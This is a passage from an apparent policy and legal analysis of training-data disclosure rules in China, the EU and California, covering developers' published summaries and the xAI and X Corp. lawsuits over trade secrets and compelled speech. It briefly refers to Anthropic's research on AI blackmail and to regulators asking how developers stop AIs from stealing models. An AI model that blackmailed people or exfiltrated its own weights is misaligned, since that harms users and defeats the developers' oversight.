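China, by contrast, regulates the composition of training data but does not make developers publish it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The agency classes it as a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the filing and registration of AI services that could shape public opinion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, says in a note to its translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

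The standard limits what it calls "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means mainly 29 kinds of content. They include promoting terrorism or extremism, inciting ethnic hatred, nine forms of discrimination, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. They also include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Checks take place at several points:

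1. Before collecting data from a source, the provider assesses a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is prohibited, it may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, it samples each source again and applies the same limit.
3. It filters all the data before training, with keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods.
4. To assess the result, people check at least 4,000 random items in each modality, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword searches or classifiers check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

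The different pass marks in the last step may allow for the mistakes of automated tools. If 4% of the items in a corpus are prohibited, which is the manual limit, a classifier that catches half of them and flags nothing else will flag 2%, which is the automated limit.

Under the standard, a provider should keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and update it at least once a week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group, which covers political content, extremism, violence and false information, and at least 100 for each form of discrimination.

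A sample of 4,000 is large enough to test the overall limit. If the true share of prohibited items is 4%, the sample will usually give a figure between about 3.4% and 4.6%. But the sample is far too small to measure a rare category. If extremist texts made up 0.005% of the corpus, as in the mock entry, the sample would contain 0.2 of them on average, so most samples would contain none. Because the test pools all 29 kinds of content, a corpus could pass with 1% extremist text, 200 times the share in the mock entry, if it contained no other prohibited content.

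The 5% limit also depends on what counts as a source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. An extremist forum would exceed the limit if the provider crawled it directly, but the same posts inside a large open dataset might be a tiny fraction of that source, so only the filters could catch them.

Of the three example categories, the standard clearly covers only extremist texts. Some manipulation manuals might count as violations of business ethics or as endangering someone's mental health. Fiction about AI is not on the list, so the standard doesn't limit how often our developer could repeat it. The only rule about the mixture of acceptable text requires a provider using foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no figure.

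The standard is based on the idea that less bad text makes a model safer. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment suggests that this is not always true, and posts from that forum would very probably fail the 5% test. The standard also requires providers to test the finished model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

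A provider that follows the standard will therefore have measurements of both its data and its model's behaviour. Regulators could collect these from many companies and look for a relationship between the two, though the pooled categories would make any relationship hard to interpret. The public would not see the measurements. Users learn about the service's limitations, the people and uses it suits, the personal information it collects, and the models and algorithms behind it, but not about the training data.

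China also has a companion standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET translated the draft into English as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The final version came out in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published its translation. According to CSET, the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A government that can limit the kinds of text used for training can use those limits against its critics, whatever effect they have on models.

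### The rules compared

| Information | EU public summary | EU documentation for regulators | California's AB 2013 | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The public | AI Office and national authorities, on request | The public | Regulators and assessors |
| Amount of text | One of three bands | Number of data points | General ranges allowed | No figure required |
| Kinds of text | General description | "Scope and main characteristics" | General characteristics, or types of labels | 29 prohibited kinds |
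| Share of each kind | No | Not specified | No | One pooled share of prohibited content, with a limit |
| Repetition | No | Possibly, as a design choice | No | No |
| Synthetic text | Whether used, and which model wrote it | As part of provenance | Whether used; purpose optional | No separate entry |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | Methods of cleaning, filtering and selection | Whether any, and why | Required for all data |
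| Fiction about AI | At most as "fiction" | Only if the provider treats it as a main characteristic | Only if the provider mentions or labels it | No |
| Consequence of breaking the rule | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | No penalty of its own | Assessed as non-compliant |

In the EU and California, developers must report how much text they used and what kinds, but not how much of each kind. The Chinese standard does link amount to kind, but it covers only prohibited content and puts all 29 kinds in a single figure. Our imaginary developer could comply with all of these rules without disclosing that it trained its model on 60 billion tokens of stories about artificial minds.

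## What have developers published, and has it helped?

Most leading developers now publish something about their training data under the Californian and European laws, but outsiders still cannot use these documents to estimate how much fiction about AI, manipulation advice or extremist writing went into a commercial model. Several companies left out details that the European form explicitly requests, while a few small open-source teams filled it in thoroughly.

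### The California statements

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI has collected "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video since about 2018. The law requires developers to describe how they cleaned their data and why, and OpenAI says it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. The summary doesn't name any kind of text, so readers can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI removed all fiction about AI from the corpus or repeated it ten times.

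Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the law's twelve topics one by one. But Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statements, reports that neither company identifies a specific dataset. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes the part most relevant to behaviour, a list of four types of data: text, images, human preferences, and "safety and adversarial data". The last two presumably include examples meant to shape how Claude acts, but Anthropic does not describe their content or amount. Anthropic's blackmail research, described earlier, is much more informative and gives token counts for the stories about well-behaved AIs that it tried. However, that research covers experiments, not the full recipe for a commercial model.

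Johnston ran Anthropic's statement through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified the whole statement as machine-written. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. For the dates when it collected public data, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

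Johnston also asked Claude to write a statement for an imaginary laboratory, based only on the text of the law and standard industry practice. Some phrases in the results were nearly identical to those in Anthropic's statement. This counts against the theory that a duty to report will make developers examine their data, because a company could produce such a statement without anyone looking at the data. Johnston nevertheless thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best of its kind, and describes xAI's as similarly vague.

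### From five European summaries to eighty

The largest developers ignored the EU's form for most of its first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reprinted everything OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about the training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models. Each company had written a single paragraph listing general sources, such as the public internet and licensed data.

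For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for completed forms and had found five by 12 January 2026. They graded these with 242 questions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score, which measures how far the document helps people act on it, mainly by exercising their rights.

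In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, by the same researchers, reported that only the summary for Microsoft's Phi had failed. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned straight A's, and Hugging Face's SmolLM also passed comfortably. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries.

These grades measure how well a developer completed the form. Only 17 of the 242 questions concern the section on data processing, and the questions follow a template that doesn't cover the share of any kind of text. A developer could therefore earn top marks without mentioning fiction about AI. The researchers also worked from the published documents, without access to the data behind them.

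The large developers mostly complied in the summer of 2026, shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 is dated 8 July. OpenAI last updated its summary for GPT-5.5 on 29 July and its summary for GPT-5.2 on 30 July.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, tracks which models have public summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, the lab thought 20 models lacked a required summary. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries.

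The list of missing summaries is preliminary. For example, it includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lab accepts that OpenAI might not need to publish a separate summary for Sol if it were built on the related GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries, including these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
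| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

### GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and "other text". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives scientific text, legal and official documents, social media posts and source code as examples of the text used.

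Neither company mentions fiction in these documents, although both models were presumably trained on many novels and the Commission suggests fiction as a type of content to report. The companies also don't say whether the training data included manipulation manuals, which could fall under "general web content".

The entries closest to extremist texts are about illegal content. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with a database of known illegal ones), so a reader can't tell which of these it used for this model. xAI lists keyword rules and classifiers without that qualifier. Neither company mentions terrorist material or reports how much it removed.

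The form asks for the domain names that supplied the most scraped content, but both companies gave types of site instead. Their lists are almost the same, in the same order: research repositories, patents, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that named the websites it crawled.

Both companies also use the same sentence to describe the languages in their data, beginning "Multilingual, with strong English coverage". One may have borrowed it from the other, or both may have taken it from a common draft. A description that fits two rival models cannot help explain why they behave differently.

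OpenAI's section on synthetic data is more useful. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated the data, and OpenAI states elsewhere that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. Both facts matter for subliminal learning. But OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. xAI identifies its generating model only as "Grok", with no version number.

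OpenAI adds that the specialised models may have written examples for "safety", along with coding, reasoning and other purposes. The "safety" examples could include stories about well-behaved AIs or lessons in refusing to help with bomb-making.

A developer can score well on this part of the form without disclosing much about behaviour. The AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 about 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data and 90% on data processing. The summary scored lower for usefulness, at 71% and 57% respectively.

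### Open models

Apertus and SmolLM3 are easier to investigate because of where their data came from. In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 summaries of training data. Meta, OpenAI and xAI ticked every category of source on the form, including private datasets and user data. The Apertus team used only public datasets, and the SmolLM3 team used only public datasets and synthetic text.

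An outsider could therefore download the Apertus datasets and estimate the shares of all three example categories, but the estimates would describe the data before the team filtered or repeated any of it. The same method would work for the public part of SmolLM3's data, but the synthetic text would have to be handled separately.

Maynard also found that the size bands reveal very little. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5. Microsoft put its Phi-4 models in the band below and answered some of the yes-or-no questions with prose. Phi-4's summary has the lowest pair of grades on the lab's list and would be of little use to a reader interested in the three examples.

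Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the form well, rich companies certainly can. They are right about the workload, but a team that uses only public data has no private suppliers or crawling strategy to conceal, so it gives up much less by being open.

Open Future suspects that the big developers all pretrain on roughly the same public web, so even complete disclosure forms would list nearly identical domains. If so, differences in behaviour between their models must come mainly from how the developers filter and repeat that text, what synthetic data they add and what they do in post-training. A category report would cover more of this than a list of sources if it gave effective shares and separated the stages of training.

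### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests that week in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

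According to Virkkunen, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AIs from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. She said more than 30 companies also received questions about complying with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. She did not name any recipients.

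Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published a week later on 1 September, probably describes the same requests. It linked them to recent incidents and said they involved dozens of companies. It also quoted a written statement from Virkkunen that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations.

The requests therefore covered training data in connection with copyright and missing paperwork. None of these accounts mentions a question about what the data contains or how it affects model behaviour. Such a question would have fitted naturally among those on safety, since providers of the most powerful models must assess the sources of those models' risks.

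The number of summaries the lab had found doubled between August and December, and the requests may have contributed. Companies also released many new models in those months, and the lab had more time to search. In August it complained that summaries were very hard to find and that it had found some only by accident.

### A wider decline

The new laws came as developers were becoming less open overall. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 a year earlier. The Index changed some of its questions in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so part of the fall may be due to those changes.

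IBM came first with 95 points, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models as missing an EU summary. A developer can evidently be open in its own documents without filling in the official form, and a researcher might well prefer the open documents to a completed form.

### Three gaps

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for results like these in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They first sort disclosures into levels by what the developer hands over. The examples in the table are invented and show what each level would mean for fiction about AI.

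| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Information about the dataset | "0.2% of distinct tokens are fiction about AI" |
| 1b | Information about the supply chain | "We licensed 900 of the novels from one publisher" |
| 2a | Answers about whether a given text is included | "Yes, this novel is in the corpus" |
| 2b | Access to part of the data | A sample of 500 of the stories |
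| 2c | Access to all of the data | Every story |

They then describe three ways in which disclosure policies fail. One is the *specification gap* between a policy's goal and the information it requires. In their privacy example, current rules require only the first level of disclosure, which can reveal that a corpus contains personal information. But a person who wants to check whether her own details are in it needs some kind of access.

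The mismatch described earlier between the EU summary's aims and its contents is a very wide gap of this kind when it comes to behaviour. A category report would close much of the gap for someone deciding what to test, particularly if the developer added sample documents, which would move the report from level 1a to 2b. The gap would remain for anyone hoping to predict behaviour, even with full access to the data.

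The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone does to ensure that those disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, which inspired many of them, and point out that nutrition labels are often wrong. In one set of checks they cite, 48% of sampled products had incorrect vitamin figures. AI disclosures are harder to check, because an inspector can buy cereal and send it to a laboratory, but nobody can buy a copy of OpenAI's corpus.

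A category report would have this gap too, and perhaps make it worse. The AI Office can easily see that a company hasn't published a form or has left out its domain names, but it can't tell from the document that a reported share of 0.2% should have been 0.6%. The developer also chooses the classifier, and might in good faith prefer the one that produces the more favourable result.

The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do or what the public understands. For example, after the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, some manufacturers added sesame to products that had not contained it and listed it on the label. This was easier than keeping every trace of sesame out of their factories. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer foods they could eat.

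OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose what their training data may contain, much as a precautionary label warns of what a product may contain. OpenAI says its data "may be protected by copyright", and Anthropic says its data may include aggregate consumer information if the web pages or datasets it used contained any. If a company were asked about behaviour in the same general terms, it could reply that its corpus may include fiction about AI, manipulative material and extremist views, which would be true of almost every large model. A rule that required a numerical range for the amount of each kind of material would prevent this answer.

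Publishing numbers could lead to a different evasion, with developers changing their data to improve the figures. A company that expected bad publicity over toxic text might filter out more of it, despite the 4chan result. Another might replace novels about hostile machines with synthetic stories about kind ones. In both cases the published share would look better, whether or not the model behaved better.

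Information overload is less of a concern. Shen and colleagues cite research by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who found that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. But the main readers of a category report would be evaluators and regulators, who can understand a table of percentages. The report would still help only if they acted on it. Neither Goodwin nor the AI Accountability Lab reports a case in which a developer changed its training data because of the Californian or European law, and the documents published under these laws are too general for an outsider to notice if one had.

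## Do trade secrets and free speech stand in the way?

In the United States, the two main legal objections to disclosing what is in training data are that publication would destroy valuable secrets and that the government cannot make developers speak. xAI has raised both in its lawsuit against California's AB 2013. No court decision described here concerns a law that requires developers to disclose what share of their training data consists of particular kinds of text, so the best guide is how judges have treated disclosure laws for AI, social media, drugs and cigarettes.

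### What a rival could learn

Developers spend heavily on deciding what to train on, and a competitor could save money by copying their choices. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request for a court order suspending AB 2013, gives legal text as an example. Many developers would use court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a legal information site, or the US Government Publishing Office. A rival that learned of these sources could collect the same text. xAI also wants to keep secret how much data it uses, how it mixes its sources and how it cleans them, because its cleaning methods show which data it believes improves its models.

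If the big developers all start from much the same public web, as Open Future suspects, the mixture is probably worth more to a rival than the names of the sources. Finding a good mixture takes many experiments. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained small models on different combinations. But a category report would disclose only a small part of the mixture, and not the part that contributes most to a model's capabilities.

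| Information | What a rival could do with it | Would a category report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of sources | Buy or crawl what it lacks | No |
| Total amount of text | See whether its own corpus is too small | Not necessarily, since a developer can publish shares alone |
| Shares of mathematics, code and science | Copy the mixture | No |
| Shares of fiction about AI, manipulation manuals and extremist texts | Copy the developer's choices about these | Yes |
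| Repetition | See which text the developer valued | Only for the reported categories |
| Filtering | Copy the method | The amount removed, but not the method |
| Synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs | Copy a safety technique | The amount and stage, but not the stories |

Even if the developer did not state how often it repeated a category, a rival could estimate this by comparing the raw and effective shares. Publishing only the effective share would prevent this. Rivals could also compare reports on successive models. If a developer tripled its synthetic stories from one model to the next, a competitor could reasonably guess that the stories had worked.

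A competitor would probably gain little from knowing what share of another company's training data is extremist text. The synthetic stories are a better example of a valuable secret, because customers will pay for a model that behaves well. The public would benefit if rivals copied a technique that worked. But a company that expected to lose its advantage immediately might spend less on finding the next technique, which is the usual argument for protecting trade secrets.

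### Ingredients and recipes

Under California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI says it uses confidentiality agreements, secure storage and strict limits on which employees can see which datasets, so it should easily meet the second condition. The dispute is mainly about whether the information AB 2013 requires developers to disclose is valuable enough to meet the first.

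*xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that companies find it easier to protect specific instructions, such as a recipe, than general descriptions, because a competitor can use the instructions directly. A developer with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method.

Supporters of AB 2013 compare the summaries it requires to the ingredient list on a food packet. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls the law "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The group notes that xAI's lawyers also compared training data to ingredients when they argued in court that it was secret.

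The comparison suits AB 2013 better than a category report, because AB 2013 covers the names of sources, while a category report would give percentages, which are closer to a recipe. xAI also cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so a developer could claim its proportions as a secret even if every dataset in the mixture is public.

Even a list of ingredients can be a trade secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI also cites, tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that made them report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists. A federal appeals court sided with the companies, partly because the lists would have made their brands much easier to copy. The lead opinion required a state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets. That standard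 would be hard to meet for a category report, because the evidence that existing fiction about AI affects large models is still indirect.

A better comparison for a category report is the nutrition panel, which gives the grams of saturated fat in a biscuit without showing which ingredients the fat came from or how to bake the biscuit. Similarly, a 0.4% share of fiction about AI does not show whether the developer licensed novels, copied fan-fiction sites or found the stories in a general web crawl. The comparison weakens as the report adds categories. A report on three kinds of text reveals little about how to build a competitive model, but one that divided the whole corpus into 40 kinds would reveal most of the developer's data recipe.

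### Secrets as property

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It posted a brief, general disclosure the next day but said the state might demand more. The lawsuit makes three claims: that AB 2013 takes xAI's property without payment, that it forces the company to speak, and that it is too vague to follow. On the last point, xAI complains that it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

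The property claim relies on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of this data and use it when assessing rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that whether the government had taken that property depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law had guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. After Congress changed the law in 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and could decide whether to apply.

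xAI argues that it had similar expectations. It began developing models in early 2023, and California's legislature did not take up AB 2013 until January 2024, yet the law covers models released since 2022. Hattingh replies that there was no long tradition of protecting general summaries of AI training data, and that companies in such a new industry should have expected regulation.

Courts usually weigh these expectations along with the economic harm and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. xAI also makes the bolder claim that California has appropriated its secrets, as if it had seized land. A court that accepted this claim would not need to weigh those factors. Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade secrets case on this theory.

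A legislature could avoid much of the dispute about expectations by requiring category reports only for models trained after the law took effect. Developers would then choose their data knowing that they would have to report on it. This would not be a complete defence, because a developer could still cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. The Supreme Court said there that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, and the developer could argue that the same is true of selling a chatbot.

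### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right to speak and its right to stay silent, even about plain facts. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to laws requiring disclosure, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases from the 1980s.

| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
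|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

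A disclosure law's chances in court therefore depend heavily on whether a judge considers the speech commercial and the facts uncontroversial. Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres provide information about state-funded abortions. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are too controversial for the test.

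Scientific uncertainty can count as controversy too. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets.

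The acrylamide and glyphosate cases suggest that a law would be safer if it required developers to disclose only how much fiction about AI is in their training data, which would not make them take a position on what it does. If the law made them describe the fiction as harmful, they could cite OpenAI's mostly negative results and the 4chan experiment as evidence of real scientific disagreement. Even an official heading such as "behaviour-relevant categories" might be worth avoiding.

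### The March ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. He found that xAI could bring the case, since California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but that the company had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described the industry in general. It had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI's claim that the law was vague also failed at this stage, partly because its complaint repeatedly used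 the word "dataset", which it had called unclear.

xAI might do better against a category report. It could show a judge in private the exact shares it would have to publish, then explain what a competitor could do with them. AB 2013 is easier to defend because companies can apparently comply without giving specifics. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts the general statements OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, xAI would have to show that its own statement would give away more than theirs. But statements that general are of little use to anyone studying a model's behaviour, so a more useful law would also be more exposed to this claim.

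Free speech was xAI's strongest argument. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a requirement to disclose something directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare AI products. He was inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, but doubted that *Zauderer* applied so far from its origins in misleading advertising. He therefore used the stricter *Central Hudson* test, and said it was too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning on free speech.

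xAI says the law is excessive because tests of a finished model tell customers more than a list of datasets does. This is a serious objection to a category report as well. If a regulator wants to know whether a model manipulates people, it can test the model. California could answer that category shares help evaluators choose better tests, but a court might ask for evidence of this, and there is none yet.

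### Tracing bias, and influencing models

Supporters of AB 2013 also argue that its summaries help people find a model's biases and limitations. According to an analysis for the California Senate, quoted in xAI's motion, the documentation would help to "identify and mitigate biases". Hattingh suggests, for example, that researchers could look for gaps in the sources and users could check the collection dates to see where a model's knowledge might be outdated.

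This argument helps show the summaries are useful, but it also creates a legal risk. xAI claimed that California was trying to influence the opinions its models express by targeting the data they learn from. Bernal disagreed, finding that the strongest language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the law suggested an attempt to control what models say.

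A category report would be harder to defend in this way, because many of its supporters want developers to change their training data and, through it, their models' behaviour. If legislators gave this as the purpose, a company could argue that the state was using disclosure to steer what models say. The law would have a better chance in court if it aimed to inform customers and evaluators and left developers free to train on whatever they liked.

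### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the company argues that the summaries are not commercial speech because they do not offer anything for sale and xAI has no economic reason to publish them. The group replies that drug companies have no economic reason to disclose dangerous interactions either, and that such laws exist because companies would otherwise stay silent. It wants the court to apply *Zauderer*.

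Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defends transparency in its brief as "an important governmental interest". The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, describes its own brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In that brief, the institute also asks for a relaxed test when laws require accurate information about commercial products.

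The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Even if xAI loses, its lawsuit can continue in the lower court, where the company could provide the specific evidence that was missing in March.

### X Corp. v. Bonta

xAI relies heavily on a case brought by X Corp., owner of the social network X. It concerned AB 587, a California law of 2022 that comes closer to a category report than AB 2013 does. Twice a year, large social media companies had to tell the attorney general whether and how their terms of service defined certain kinds of content:

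- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalisation
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference
- distribution of controlled substances, which the legislature added later.

The companies also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had flagged and acted on, how often people had viewed or shared those posts, and how many decisions they had reversed on appeal. They had to break these figures down by category, type of post, type of media, and who or what had flagged the post. Law professor Eric Goldman calculates in a post on his blog, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), that these requirements originally created a grid of at least 161 items. A company that omitted or misrepresented information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

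A district judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*. He reasoned that companies only had to describe their existing policies, and that a factual report does not become controversial just because its subject is. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the category reports were probably not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied, and that the requirement would probably fail that test because California had not tailored it narrowly to the state's goal of making companies open about their policies.

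The court objected to only some kinds of disclosure. It accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but it objected to making companies restate their practices in the state's categories, because that would reveal their opinions on what Sokhansanj and Arnold quote the court as calling "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". For example, a company that had to say whether it defined "disinformation" would be taking a position on whether anyone should police it.

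### Is counting extremist texts any different?

A developer could make a good case that reporting its share of extremist texts is much the same. Extremism was one of the categories in AB 587, and someone has to decide which texts belong in it. The mock entry's definition, "texts that advocate violence for a political or religious cause", clearly covers a terrorist's manifesto, but it may also cover speeches calling for armed revolt against a dictator and some passages of scripture. Deciding whether to count these as extremist would be a political judgement.

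The column on treatment raises another problem, because a developer that reports removing nine tenths of its extremist texts reveals its opinion of what a model should learn from. In the same way, a platform that publishes its removal figures reveals its opinion of what people should be allowed to post. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more wary of disclosures that imply a product is harmful, and few customers would read "extremist texts: 0.003%" as neutral.

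California could reply that AB 587 was about how companies policed other people's public conversations, while a category report would describe the contents of a product. If the law defined the category, the developer would only have to count the text that fit. It would not have to say whether it agreed with the definition or whether such text was bad for the model. It could also publish its own explanation beside the figure, and could even cite the 4chan experiment to argue that some abusive text is beneficial.

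These differences would probably help, but this category still looks more like AB 587 than AB 2013, which does not make developers sort their data by political content. The other two examples are safer. Whether a story has an artificial mind as a character is rarely a political question. Manipulation manuals are also mostly uncontroversial, although a broad definition could include guides to political campaigning.

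A neutral definition would therefore matter most for extremist texts. One definition could cover any text that urges readers to kill or injure people, whatever the cause. This avoids deciding which causes are extreme, but it would include ordinary criminal threats and miss recruitment material that never mentions violence. It would be easier to defend in court, though evaluators would learn less from it about ideology.

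Deciding who should write the definition is also difficult. If each developer writes its own, its choice reveals its opinions, which was the problem in *X Corp.* If the state writes it, that may go against Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested subject. Developers could avoid both problems by reporting the result of running a published classifier. "This program flagged 0.2% of our tokens" is a factual statement, even if the developer dislikes the program. For rare text, however, most of the flagged tokens could be mistakes, and correcting for them would again require people to judge individual documents.

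Legislators could limit how much of a disclosure law a court strikes down by putting each category in a separate provision. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the rest of AB 587 could survive without the category reports. With separate provisions, a court could more easily strike down the duty to report extremist texts and keep the duty to report fiction about AI.

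### Would confidential filing help?

Filing the figures with a regulator would largely solve the trade-secret problem, because competitors would not see them. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, instead lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. But under that rule, a developer that considered all its figures secret could publish a report without any.

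Oregon's drug-pricing law requires manufacturers to report to a state agency, which publishes most of the information but withholds trade secrets unless it decides that disclosure is in the public interest. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, challenged the law as both compelled speech and a taking of property. The Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

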